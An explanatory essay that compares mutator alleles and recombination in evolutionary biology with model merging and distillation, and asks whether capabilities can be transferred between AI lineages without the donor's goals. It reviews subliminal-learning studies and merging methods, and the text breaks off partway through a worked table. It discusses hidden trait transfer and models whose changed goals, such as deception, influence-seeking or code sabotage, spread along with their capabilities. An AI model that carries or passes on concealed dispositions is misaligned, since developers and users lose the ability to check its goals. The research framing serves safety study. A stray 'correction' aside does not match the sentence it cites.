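# Model merging and distillation as recombination among AI lineages

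## Mutator alleles, recombination and lineages of AI models

Model merging and distillation can transfer an ability from one AI model to another. Merging combines the parameters of several models into a single set, while distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. Both usually cost far less than building the ability from scratch, but they can also transfer traits the developer did not want, such as a preference of the donor model.

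Some gene variants raise the mutation rate of the organism that carries them. Most of the extra mutations that matter are harmful, yet such a variant can take over a population if it stays linked to one of the rare useful mutations it caused. Sexual reproduction breaks this link by mixing genes from different parents. Evolutionary biologists have studied this process for decades and have worked out fairly precisely when it separates the variant from the useful mutation. If merging and distillation can similarly separate capabilities from goals, one line of AI models can acquire a capability from another without acquiring its goals. Otherwise, the goals are passed on with the capability.

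### Mutators and hitchhiking

A mutation is a change in an organism's DNA, often a copying error. An allele is one of the alternative versions of a gene. Cells proofread and repair their DNA, and a mutator allele is one that impairs this process, letting more mutations through across the whole genome. Zhu, Beichman and Harris (2025), in *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate*, explain that selection is usually expected to act against mutator alleles because harmful mutations outnumber beneficial ones. They add that most mutations are neutral or only weakly harmful, so a modest rise in the mutation rate only slightly reduces fitness (the number of offspring an organism leaves, relative to its competitors).

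In the simplest models, a mutator allele has no effect of its own on survival, so its fate depends entirely on the other mutations in the same genome. How long they stay together depends on how the organism reproduces. In asexual reproduction, as de Visser (2007) explains in *Bacterial Solutions to the Problem of Sex*, offspring inherit a more or less unaltered genome from one parent. Suppose a bacterium has a mutator allele, and one of its extra mutations confers resistance to an antibiotic just as the drug arrives. Its descendants replace everyone else's, and all of them carry the mutator allele, although the allele does not itself help them survive the drug. In this process, called hitchhiking, a variant spreads because organisms inherit it together with a beneficial one.

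Hitchhiking is common in the laboratory. In the best-known case, Richard Lenski's long-term experiment, twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* have grown in the same sugar-poor medium for more than 60,000 generations. *The Mutator Phenotype*, a review that connects microbial evolution with cancer, reports that mutators took over completely in six of the twelve. *Mutation bias and GC content shape antimutator invasions* (Couce and Tenaillon, 2019) attributes such takeovers to timing. A strongly beneficial mutation helps immediately, while harmful ones take time to accumulate, so a mutator can take over before it suffers most of the harm. Mutators found in clinics and experiments raise the mutation rate between ten and a thousand times. The harm does build up eventually, and one of Lenski's populations evolved a lower mutation rate again after a mutator had dominated it for more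 than 10,000 generations.

A mutator can fail even with full linkage. Couce, Guelfo and Blázquez (2013), in *Mutational Spectrum Drives the Rise of Mutator Bacteria*, simulated an asexual population that needed a single beneficial mutation, which mutators were a hundred times as likely as normal cells to produce. In 90.1% of 35,000 runs, the normal cells, which were far more numerous, acquired the mutation and took over before any adapted mutator had established itself. In another 9.3%, both kinds of adapted cell coexisted for a while, but the normal cells always won because they carried fewer harmful mutations. Mutators won the remaining 0.6%. When their version of the beneficial mutation was 1.8 times as advantageous, they won 12.2%. How beneficial a mutator's mutations are can therefore matter as much as how many it produces.

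Mutator alleles also need a population with room for improvement. Once the population reaches a balance between new mutations and selection, a rare allele that lowers the mutation rate can invade instead. Theorists call this the Reduction Principle, and *Evolution under Stochastic Transmission* (2025) notes that it assumes constant mutation rates. If the invading allele's rate fluctuates randomly between generations, the outcome also depends on the pattern of fluctuation, the strength of selection and the rate of recombination. *Estimation of the SNP Mutation Rate in Two Vegetatively Propagating Species* reports low mutation rates in two species of duckweed, a floating plant that mostly clones itself, even though mutators are expected to thrive in clones. It suggests that strongly beneficial mutations may be too rare in these species for a mutator to spread alongside them.

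### How fast recombination breaks an association

In sexual reproduction, each parent passes on one set of genes, made by reshuffling the two sets it inherited. This reshuffling, called recombination, can separate alleles that the parent inherited together.

Write M for the mutator allele and B for a beneficial mutation at some other place (locus) in the genome. The strength of their association is

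D = (share of genomes with both M and B) − (share with M) × (share with B).

D is zero when carrying M tells you nothing about carrying B. Let r be the probability that recombination separates the two loci in one generation. Then a fraction 1 − r of the next generation's half-sets keep the old combination, and a fraction r combine an allele at one locus with a randomly drawn allele at the other. With random mating and no selection, the share of genomes with both M and B becomes (1 − r) times its old value plus r times the product of the two separate shares. Subtracting that product from both sides leaves D(next) = (1 − r) D(now), and repeating the step t times gives

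D(t) = (1 − r)^t D(0).

Suppose half the population carries M, and exactly the same half carries B. Then D(0) = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

| Generation | D at r = 0 | B-carriers that also have M | D at r = 1/2 | B-carriers that also have M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.125 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.0625 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.0078 | 51.6% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.0002 | 50.0% |

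In the asexual case (r = 0), the association never weakens. For genes on different chromosomes (r = 1/2), it nearly disappears within five generations, and B-carriers are then about as likely as non-carriers to have M. Genes close together on one chromosome fall in between. At r = 0.01, the association takes about 69 generations to halve.

### Recombination cuts both ways

Recombination separates mutators from the beneficial mutations they cause, but it also separates them from the harmful ones, which are far more common. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* describes this for sexual species: most of a mutator's harmful mutations land on other chromosomes and quickly recombine away, after which selection against them no longer affects the mutator.

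A simple approximation captures the size of the effect. Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, estimate the selection on an allele that modifies the mutation rate as

selection ≈ s × t × ΔU,

where s is the average loss of fitness per mutation, ΔU is the change in the number of mutations per genome per generation, and t is the number of generations for which a mutation stays with the allele that caused it. Under free recombination t is about 2. (This follows from the decay formula: 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.) With s = 0.01, the value they use, a mutator that adds 0.005 harmful mutations per generation pays 0.01 × 2 × 0.005, or one hundredth of one percent of fitness.

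In an asexual population, only selection limits t. A mutation that lowers fitness by 1% lasts for about 100 generations before selection removes it, so t is about 100 and the same mutator loses half a percent of its fitness, fifty times as much as in a sexual population. *Low Spontaneous Mutation Rate in Complex Multicellular Eukaryotes*, a study of brown algae, puts the mutation rate at which chance overwhelms further selection for accuracy at 1/N in an asexual population of effective size N and 1/(2Ns) in a sexual one. With s = 0.01 and equal effective population sizes, the sexual rate is again fifty times higher. In the long run, then, selection for a low mutation rate is stronger in asexual populations.

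These figures are all rough. Sung and colleagues warn that biologists do not know s and t well and that both probably vary between organisms. *Dynamics of mutators of arbitrary dominance in humans*, a 2026 preprint by Saeidi, Sella and colleagues, derives the selection coefficient from the same two generations of linkage. On their assumptions, an allele that makes parents with two copies pass on three extra mutations per child reduces fitness by about 0.00024. This small reduction is enough to keep the allele rare in a population with the effective size of our ancestors'. The model fits the frequencies of six of the seven known human mutators, but it would fit them under a wide range of parameters, so this is a fairly weak test.

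Recombination greatly reduces the harm a mutator suffers from bad mutations, but theorists still expect mutators to fail in sexual populations because recombination reduces the benefit from good mutations even more. Suppose a beneficial mutation raises fitness by 10% and starts as one copy in a million. It needs about 145 generations to reach half the population. An asexual mutator spreads with it throughout. A sexual mutator on a different chromosome stays with it for two generations on average, in which time the mutation's share grows by about a fifth, from 1 to 1.2 in a million. The mutation then keeps spreading without the mutator. Meanwhile, new harmful mutations arise every generation, and each reduces fitness from the start.

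*Beneficial mutations, hitchhiking and the evolution of mutation rates in sexual populations* (Johnson, 1999) formally models three forces on a mutator, an allele that raises the mutation rate. The mutator is harmed by its association with harmful mutations, helped by its association with beneficial ones, and helped further if less accurate copying uses fewer resources. Recombination weakens the beneficial associations faster than the harmful ones, which leaves the mutator worse off on balance.

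*Elevated mutation rates are unlikely to evolve in sexual species* simulates a sexual species under steady climate change. High mutation rates evolved only if the mutator was completely linked to the trait under selection and at least 25% of mutations were beneficial, or, without complete linkage, if half of all mutations were beneficial. The proportion of beneficial mutations is far lower in real organisms, but it might come close to these levels in engineered systems such as AI models.

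Under recombination, a population keeps the useful mutations that a mutator allele produced and can still lose the allele itself. *Inference of Candidate Germline Mutator Loci in Humans from Genome-Wide Haplotype Data* points out that even a rare mutator can contribute many new mutations and so influence the whole population for as long as it persists.

### The yeast experiment

For a long time this was only theory. In *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*, Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski (2011) reported what they describe as the first experiment on mutators in sexual populations. Baker's yeast suits such an experiment because it can live with one set of chromosomes (haploid) or two (diploid) and can reproduce with or without sex.

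The researchers replaced *MSH2*, a gene that helps repair mismatched DNA, with a drug-resistance gene, so that they could count mutators by moving colonies onto plates containing the drug. In haploid cells, deleting *MSH2* raised the mutation rate at a test gene 60-fold. Each population started with about half mutators and half normal cells. Every day the researchers diluted the culture a thousandfold into fresh medium, which allowed about ten generations of growth, and they continued for around 150 generations. The sexual populations followed the same routine, except that after every three days of growth they spent three days in a medium that makes yeast form haploid spores. The researchers then killed the cells that had not formed spores, let the spores mate at random, and resumed the daily dilutions.

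| Population | Mutator frequency over about 150 generations | Rough selection per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Asexual diploid | Rose in all ten, neared fixation in seven | 0.023 in favor |
| Asexual haploid | Fell toward extinction in all ten | 0.031 against |
| Sexual diploid | Fell from about 50% toward loss in every one | 0.070 against, if the harm is recessive |

The mutator allele appears to have risen in the asexual diploids by hitchhiking. Before the experiment, the diploid mutator was about as fit as the normal strain (1.005 to 1, not a significant difference), so an initial advantage could not explain its rise. Mutator clones isolated after 180 generations had a relative fitness of about 1.09. They had acquired beneficial mutations, and the mutator allele had spread with them.

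The starting share of 50% is probably not a serious problem, even though a new mutator in nature starts as a single cell. *Selection on mutators is not frequency-dependent*, a later paper by Raynes and Weinreich, reports simulations of asexual populations in which neither the strength nor the direction of selection on a mutator depended on its initial frequency.

The decline in the sexual populations is much harder to interpret, as Raynes and colleagues acknowledge, because their sexual and asexual diploids differed in more than recombination. Only the sexual ones passed through a haploid stage. Many severe mutations are recessive, meaning that a second, intact copy of the gene hides their effects. A haploid spore has no second copy, so a mutation that a diploid cell survives can kill it. The researchers estimate that the mutator's disadvantage in the sexual populations was larger than its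 advantage in the asexual diploids, and large enough to explain the decline without any effect of recombination. They could not rule out that the deletion also harms haploid or mating cells directly, apart from the mutations it causes.

The mutator lost in all ten haploid populations, which never mated, so recombination cannot explain those losses. In the sexual populations, separating the mutator from its beneficial mutations would remove its gains, but this alone would not drive it down at 7% per generation, so something must have been harming it. Recombination also had few chances to act in these populations, because they mated only once every 30 generations or so, about five times in the whole experiment.

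The experiment is good evidence that mutators hitchhike in clones, but it is only compatible with the theory's other claim, that recombination stops them. Sniegowski (2017), one of the three experimenters, similarly said in lecture slides six years later that recombination should suppress mutators but that this has been difficult to demonstrate conclusively.

### Gene transfer in bacteria

Bacteria reproduce asexually, but they exchange genes by taking up loose DNA from their surroundings (transformation), passing it between cells in direct contact (conjugation), or receiving it from viruses (transduction). Sung and colleagues note that in many bacterial species the ratio of recombination to mutation is comparable to that in multicellular organisms. Raynes and colleagues cite estimates that gene transfer accounts for 1.6% to 32.6% of some bacterial genomes, and suggest it may be one reason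 mutators have not taken over natural bacterial populations.

*Mutators and sex in bacteria* (Tenaillon, Le Nagard and colleagues, 2000) had already modeled this conflict. Mutators spread in asexual populations because they stay associated with the rare favorable mutations they generate, and in the model even rare genetic exchange sharply reduces selection for them. This may help explain why strong mutators make up only a few percent of natural isolates but became dominant in half of Lenski's populations. Transfers between AI lineages may be occasional rather than a routine part of reproduction. On this model, they could have an effect even if they were rare, provided that each one separated the useful trait from the lineage's other traits.

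*Conservative Sex and the Benefits of Transformation* (2013) also provides experimental support. In its evolution experiment, bacterial populations that could take up DNA fixed fewer new mutations than populations that could not, and no mutators emerged in the populations that could. The ability to take up DNA was a burden in benign conditions but helped the cells keep their fitness under stress. This is arguably better evidence than the yeast result, because the difference between haploid and diploid stages does not complicate it.

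*(Correction: the last sentence above slipped into the first person. It should read: "This is cleaner evidence than the yeast result, because no difference between haploid and diploid stages gets in the way.")*

Besides broken associations, another possible explanation is that a mutator takes up a working copy of the DNA-repair gene it lacks and stops being a mutator. Couce and Tenaillon mention signs that bacteria often exchange such genes.

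Gene transfer can also increase the benefit of a high mutation rate. In *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, Cooper (2007) evolved *E. coli* for 1,000 generations with and without a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) that could transfer genes between cells, at a normal mutation rate and at one about 30 times higher, with eight lines per treatment. At the high rate, fitness rose by about 43% with transfer and 32% without; at the normal rate, it rose by 32% and 29%. Beneficial mutations in different cells compete, and most are lost unless transfer lets one lineage collect several of them. Every cell within a line had the same mutation rate, so the experiment shows how fast a population improves but not whether a mutator would outcompete other cells within it.

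### The AI counterpart

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts step by step. Developers first train a base model on an enormous body of text, at great expense, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning can change all the weights, or it can leave them frozen and train an adapter, a small set of weight changes that developers can store and share separately. In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model.

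A lineage is a line of models in which each derives from an earlier one by copying, further training or merging. Copying a model's weights is asexual reproduction in the strictest sense, because the copy has all of the original's capabilities (what it can do) and dispositions (what it tends to choose or favor). Dispositions serve as a measurable proxy for goals.

Suppose models in two lineages help to build their successors. In the first, the developers and their models reject any change whose effect on the successor's goals they cannot check. In the second, the developers try bolder changes and keep whatever performs best, and the models hold their goals loosely enough to accept this. The second lineage produces more variants, and so more useful ones, but it also produces successors with changed goals. If people adopt those successors for their capabilities, the changed goals spread too,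 even if they contributed nothing to performance.

In this story, the loose method of producing successors and the changed goals both hitchhike with the capability. The method corresponds to the mutator allele, and the goals correspond to one of the mutations it causes, harmless or harmful, that happens to share a genome with a beneficial one. A transfer could separate the capability from the method, the goals, both or neither.

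Merging and distillation are the candidates for recombination. Each is meant to transfer a capability from one model, the donor, to another, the recipient. If only the capability transfers, the careful lineage can keep pace without adopting the donor's goals. If the donor's disposition transfers too (co-transfer), the exchange spreads those goals further than copying alone would have.

The comparison is imperfect in several ways. Mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful, while developers choose which changes to try and discard most failures before release. The share of useful variants can therefore be far higher than in nature, and the simulation of sexual species suggests that a high enough share lets mutators succeed even without complete linkage. Transfer between models also resembles bacterial gene transfer more than sex, since the donor loses nothing and the recipient need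 not give up half of what it has. Finally, averaging two models' weights blends them, whereas recombination reshuffles discrete genes.

The largest difference is in r. In an organism, r depends mainly on where two genes lie, and a geneticist can measure it once for a given pair. A model has no known map that puts a capability and a disposition in separate places, and the two may depend on the same weights. The chance of separating them may change with the method, the models and the data, so researchers have to measure it for each transfer.

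A disposition may be weaker in the recipient because the transfer left it behind, or because any further training would have weakened it, much as the mutator declined in haploid yeast that never mated. Distinguishing these explanations requires a control in which the donor itself undergoes comparable training without any transfer.

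## Choosing a transfer route and a measure of success

Anyone planning a transfer, or a control for one, first needs to know whether they have access to the donor's weights, the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), or only the text it writes. They also need to know how closely the donor and recipient are related, because some routes work only between models with the same base.

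### Access and relatedness

Anyone who has a model's weights can also run it, record its probabilities and collect its text. Most leading commercial models do not expose their probabilities, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and *SODA* (2026) treats access to GPT-5 and Claude for distillation as text-only in practice. Combining weights is therefore mostly limited to openly released models and to developers working with their own.

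Combining weights also requires a shared base model. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short distance, as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, so two versions of one base stay close together. For two fully trained models, they give an upper bound on the damage from averaging:

loss(average) − mean loss of the two models ≤ (c/8) × (distance between their weights)²

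Here loss measures prediction error, and c limits how sharply the loss can curve. Doubling the distance allows four times the damage.

Separately trained models are also hard to average, even if their architectures are identical, because their units may be in different orders. Suppose one network's first unit responds to negation and its second to plurals, while the other network has them the other way round. Both networks work, but averaging them produces two units that each respond half to negation and half to plurals. A network with k hidden layers of n units has (n!)^k equivalent orderings, and nothing makes separate training runs settle on the same one. Some methods match up the units before averaging. Models fine-tuned from a shared base avoid the problem because fine-tuning preserves the order. Adapters likewise fit only the base they were trained on.

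Distillation needs no common base. Distilling on probabilities is simplest if both models use the same tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, because otherwise the donor's probabilities refer to a different list of tokens. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that the strongest donors for web tasks usually provide neither their full probabilities nor a shared tokenizer. The requirement is becoming less strict. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) describes several methods that work across tokenizers, and *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) adds another. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared the models only on the tokens that both tokenizers number identically.

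| Access to the donor | Relation to the recipient | Route | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same base | Averaging | No further training; the result costs no more to run than one model | Blends everything in both models |
| Weights of the donor and its base | Same base | Task vector (donor's weights minus base weights) | Developer can scale or subtract the donor's changes | Includes every change fine-tuning made, wanted or not |
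| Adapter | Same base | Shared adapter | Small, easy to remove, leaves the base untouched | Includes every change fine-tuning made; tied to one base |
| Token probabilities | Any base, preferably the same tokenizer | Distillation on probabilities | Most information per token | Rarely available from commercial donors; filtering the text leaves the donor's probabilities intact |
| Text only | Any | Distillation on text | Works with any donor; developer can read and filter the data | Less information per token; copies the donor's style along with its decisions |

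When several routes are available, probabilities are the efficient choice, but they also carry information about traits other than the intended capability. Tang and colleagues found that animal preferences transferred more consistently, and with less training, through probabilities than through text. Reading and filtering the text is only a partial safeguard because of subliminal learning, in which a recipient acquires a donor's trait from data with no visible connection to it. In the usual experiment, researchers instruct the donor to love owls, for example, and have it write lists of numbers. They then train the recipient on those lists and ask for its favorite animal.

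None of the five routes by itself isolates a capability. Any separation has to come from the choice of data, the merge proportions or a later correction.

### Retention

A transfer separates a capability from a disposition if the recipient keeps much of the first and little of the second. For each of them,

retention = (recipient's score − baseline) / (donor's score − baseline),

where the baseline is the score of a base model without the relevant training. A retention of 0% means that nothing arrived, and 100% means that the recipient matches the donor. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, apply this correction to merged adapters. One of their capability tests has two possible answers, so guessing alone scores 50%. Without the correction, retention on that test would have looked about nine points higher.

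In this invented example, a developer transfers a coding ability from a donor that also tends to recommend one company's products:

| | Baseline | Donor | Recipient | Recipient ÷ donor | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 20 | 80 | 65 | 81% | 45/60 = 75% |
| Disposition | 2 | 42 | 12 | 29% | 10/40 = 25% |

The recipient has three quarters of the donor's added ability and one quarter of its added bias. Whether this is good enough depends on what the bias is. A quarter of the donor's preference for certain products may be tolerable, but a quarter of its tendency to sabotage code is probably not.

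Retention becomes unstable if the donor barely differs from the baseline. With a baseline of 20, a donor at 24 and a recipient at 23, retention is again 75%, but a one-point error in the recipient's score moves it to 50% or 100%. Retention can also be negative, if the recipient moves away from the donor. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found that one model, Qwen2.5-7B, named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from donors with a preference for those animals.

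Van der Weijden and colleagues report log-odds ratios instead of retention, and these depend heavily on how common an answer already was. In their experiments, Qwen named Donald Trump as its favorite politician in about 0.06% of answers after ordinary training and about 78% after training on numbers from a donor that favored him. That is a log-odds ratio of about 8.6, whereas a rise from 40% to 78% would give only about 1.7. Readers need the underlying rates to know how often the recipient will show the disposition.

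### Controls

Training can change a recipient regardless of its donor's preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained recipients on number lists from donors that each preferred one of 30 colors. The untrained model gave blue 88.5% of the probability among those colors. Early in training, blue became less likely in the recipients of 29 of the 30 donors, and most other colors became more likely. Comparing recipients only with the untrained model would have counted many of these increases as transfer.

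The basic control is therefore a second recipient, trained in the same way on the unmodified donor's output. Suppose this control scores 8 on the disposition in the invented example, instead of 2. Then only 4 of the recipient's 10 extra points come from the donor's bias, and retention drops from 25% to 10%. If the control scores 0, retention rises to 30%.

Comparing against the unmodified donor can be unfair. Tang and colleagues gave some donors a preference by training them on synthetic documents that presented an animal as the one people love most. An unmodified donor would lack both the preference and any training on such documents. They therefore used a placebo donor, trained on similar documents that never mentioned animals, so that the donors differed mostly in the preference.

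Merging requires other controls, because mixing anything into a donor's weights may weaken its traits. Zhou and Rodolà mixed their adapters with random ones of matched size and with harmless ones trained for unrelated tasks. If random changes weaken a disposition as much as a real partner does, what the partner learned doesn't explain the loss. If the merged model is trained further, the donor needs the same training without the merge. For example, if that training alone lowers the donor's disposition score from 42 to 15, a merged model's score of 12 is poor evidence of separation.

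Repeating the experiment with different random seeds shows how much the result varies by chance, but only in the steps that get new seeds. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the seed used to generate the donor's data affected the result much more than the seed used to train the recipient. Van der Weijden and colleagues used five training seeds, but every recipient for a given trait learned from the same 10,000 examples. Their confidence intervals probably understate the uncertainty because they leave out the larger source of variation.

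With enough runs, researchers can also detect effects too small to matter in practice. Tang and colleagues counted the runs in which the recipient scored higher on the donor's animal than every control did. Among small models that differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 5,010 runs met this standard, compared with a 95th percentile of 586 expected by chance. This is clear evidence of transfer, but the median gain in those runs was only 0.8 percentage points.

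### Choosing which traits to test

Van der Weijden and colleagues point out that Cloud and colleagues, who discovered subliminal learning, did not specify a procedure for choosing which traits to test. If researchers test many traits and report mainly those that transferred, the effect looks more general than it is. A developer who wants to call a transfer clean can just as easily introduce the opposite bias by reporting mainly the traits that did not transfer.

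In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested preferences for 16 animals and found that several, including those for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, did not transfer. A preference for peacocks did not transfer after two passes through the data but did after ten. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for eagles transferred weakly with a small adapter and strongly with a larger one. A report that a trait does not transfer therefore has to state the training settings.

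The simplest protection is to fix the list of traits before training and drop a trait only if the donor doesn't show it. Van der Weijden and colleagues chose actors and politicians partly by how often the model already named them, taking two from the most common answers, two from the middle and two from the rarest. Similarly, before comparing the two retentions, Zhou and Rodolà defined the useful range of merge proportions as those at which the trained capability kept at least half its strength, averaged over their models.

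Researchers can also train one recipient per trait and test each recipient on every trait. Zhao and Zhong did this with 30 traits at a time. They subtracted each donor's average and each answer's average, because some donors shift all the answers and some answers become more common whatever the donor prefers. The remaining values show which traits a donor transfers more strongly than these general shifts would predict.

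### Behavior as a proxy for goals

Researchers have no accepted way to read a goal from a model's weights, so they measure dispositions through behavior, such as which animal a model names, which product it recommends, or how often it gives harmful advice. A goal should influence choices in many situations, including ones that no test covers. Two models with different goals can also behave identically in a test where both goals lead to the same choices.

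Even a simple preference can be hard to measure. Nief and colleagues trained recipients on numbers generated by a donor that preferred wolves, using an opening instruction that described the model as ChatGPT. The recipients named wolves in 97.9% of answers under the same instruction, 13.0% with no instruction, and 0.9% under an instruction that described the model as Qwen. A developer who tested only with the Qwen instruction would have concluded that nothing had transferred.

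Scoring causes errors too. Nief and colleagues searched the answers for the animal's name, which misses recipients that answer "wolverine" instead of "wolf". Van der Weijden and colleagues found that training on numbers from animal-loving donors reduced Qwen's share of valid answers from about 99% to about 50%, so a low count for an animal may partly reflect invalid answers. When another model judges the answers, the result may depend on the choice of judge and cutoff. Zhou and Rodolà repeated their main analysis at six combinations of cutoffs, and the direction of the effect never reversed. A second judge from a different developer agreed well with the first, with a kappa of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One human also agreed well with the first judge on a small sample.

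A donor's own score also doesn't fully predict what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues moved the statements about a favorite animal from the end of each training document to the beginning. Donors trained this way were about as biased as before but transferred much less. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the donors' preference but weakened the transfer.

A developer who tests only for the disposition they know about may miss related ones. In Zhao and Zhong's experiments, at least one other trait gained more than the donor's own in 678 of 900 cases. Chance alone would produce about 870 such cases, so the donor's trait gained the most more often than chance predicts, but it usually did not. When one recipient was trained on numbers from a donor that preferred vermilion, its log-probability for vermilion rose by only 0.16 relative to a control, while its log-probability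 for red rose by 10.89.

Colors have obvious neighbors to test, but nobody has a comparable list for goals. Most of these experiments also cover narrow preferences, such as those for animals and colors, so a failure to transfer one is weak evidence about whether a disposition to deceive or to seek influence would transfer. A negative result may not even hold for the same trait in another recipient. Tang and colleagues found that a partly trained model could transfer a preference more strongly to later versions of itself than to a copy of itself, so testing a donor on its own copy can underestimate what it will pass on to other models.

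## Combining weights: model soups, task arithmetic and shared adapters

A developer can attempt a transfer without any training if they have the donor's weights and their own model comes from the same base. The methods combine the models' weights using arithmetic, and differ mainly in how they handle a weight that two models have changed in different ways.

### Model soups

Developers often fine-tune a base model many times with different settings, keep the version that scores best on held-out data, and discard the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the versions instead. For k fine-tuned models with weights θ₁ to θₖ, the uniform soup is

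θ(soup) = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / k.

A few bad models can make this average less accurate. To make a greedy soup, the developer ranks the models by accuracy on held-out data, starts with the best, and tries adding the others in order, keeping each one only if the average remains at least as accurate on that data. The greedy soup therefore cannot do worse on the held-out data than the best single model.

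In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, 72 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. They also tested the resulting models on five harder image sets, including sketches.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Average on the five other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup (5 of the 72 models) | 81.03% | 50.75% |
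| Ensemble (averaged predictions) | 81.19% | 50.77% |

A soup takes no more compute to run than a single model, unlike an ensemble, which has to run all of its models. The gains on text were smaller. With BERT, an older language model, the greedy soup tied with the best single model on two of four tasks and beat it by 0.7 and 0.5 points on the other two.

In the soup experiments, averaging two models helped more when their changes from the base differed more in direction. Averaging could fail for models fine-tuned at high learning rates (large training steps), which end up far from the base.

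The models in these soups had all learned the same task, so averaging them improved an existing ability without adding a new one. To give a recipient model an ability it lacks, a developer has to isolate what fine-tuning changed in the donor.

### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, isolate it by subtraction. The task vector is

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base),

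and a developer applies it to a model with weights θ by computing

θ(new) = θ + λτ,

where λ is a scaling factor chosen on held-out data. Applying τ to the base with λ = 1 just gives back the fine-tuned model. The paper studies three operations:

- Addition, τ₁ + τ₂, to combine tasks.
- Negation, −τ, to remove a task or a behavior.
- Analogy, τ(C) + (τ(B) − τ(A)), to approximate a fourth task D when A is to B as C is to D.

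The addition experiments used eight image-recognition tasks, ranging from satellite photographs to traffic signs. Models made by adding two task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models. The best model made from all eight kept 91.2%.

These percentages are plain ratios to the donors' scores, so they include what CLIP could already do before fine-tuning. The three versions in the paper averaged 48.3%, 55.2% and 64.8% on the eight tasks before fine-tuning, and 90.2%, 92.5% and 94.0% after it. If the earlier scores are subtracted, merged pairs keep roughly 96% to 98% of what fine-tuning added, and merges of all eight keep 72% to 81%, depending on the version. These figures are rough because they are calculated from averages over the tasks.

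Subtracting a task vector can also weaken a model on that task. Subtracting the vectors one at a time from the largest CLIP model lowered its average accuracy on the targeted tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs dropped from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency. Adding a random vector of the same size changed nothing, so the effect depended on the vector's direction.

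The analogies are the least familiar of the three. Suppose a developer wants to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative but has labels only for reviews from Yelp, another website. The developer fine-tunes one model on the labeled Yelp reviews, one on unlabeled Yelp text and one on unlabeled Amazon text, and computes

τ(Amazon sentiment) ≈ τ(Yelp sentiment) + τ(Amazon text) − τ(Yelp text).

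In T5-base, a mid-sized model, this raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 90.8% to 92.7%. Training on labeled Amazon reviews gave 93.2%. The largest model gained only 0.4 points, but it also had little room for improvement. In principle, a developer could use the same subtraction to remove a disposition from a donor's task vector, if they had a second model with the disposition but not the capability.

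Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, and they speculate that this limits interference when the vectors are added. The exceptions were related tasks, such as two that both involve reading digits. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) identifies a more specific condition for addition to work, called weight disentanglement, in which each task's vector changes the model's behavior on that task's inputs but not on other inputs. The paper shows that this property is stronger after fine-tuning a linearized version of the model, in which outputs change in proportion to changes in the weights.

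Weight disentanglement separates tasks by their inputs, so it gives little assurance that merging can separate traits that appear on the same inputs. For example, a donor model might write good code but also slip one company's products into it. A single task vector contains both traits, and scaling it changes them together.

### TIES and DARE

Adding several vectors causes interference when the models' changes to the same weight differ. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds. One model may depend on a large change to a weight that barely changed in another, so averaging dilutes it. Or one model may have raised a weight that the other lowered, so the changes partly cancel. These sign conflicts occur even between two models fine-tuned for the same task, and they become more common as more models are merged.

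TIES handles this in three steps:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest changes and set the rest to zero. Keeping the top 20% left performance about the same across eleven fine-tuned models.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the remaining changes. The sign of the total is the elected sign.
3. Merge. For each weight, average only the nonzero changes that have the elected sign. Multiply the result by λ and add it to the base.

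*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, which sets each change τ in a task vector to zero with probability p before the merge and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p). The expected change to each weight is still p × 0 + (1 − p) × τ/(1 − p) = τ. Each unit in a network sums contributions from many weights, so the random errors this introduces tend to cancel.

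A model with three weights is enough to show what each method does. Models A and B below are fine-tuned from the same base.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| Model A | 1.6 | −2.4 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 1.1 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| Task vector of A | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
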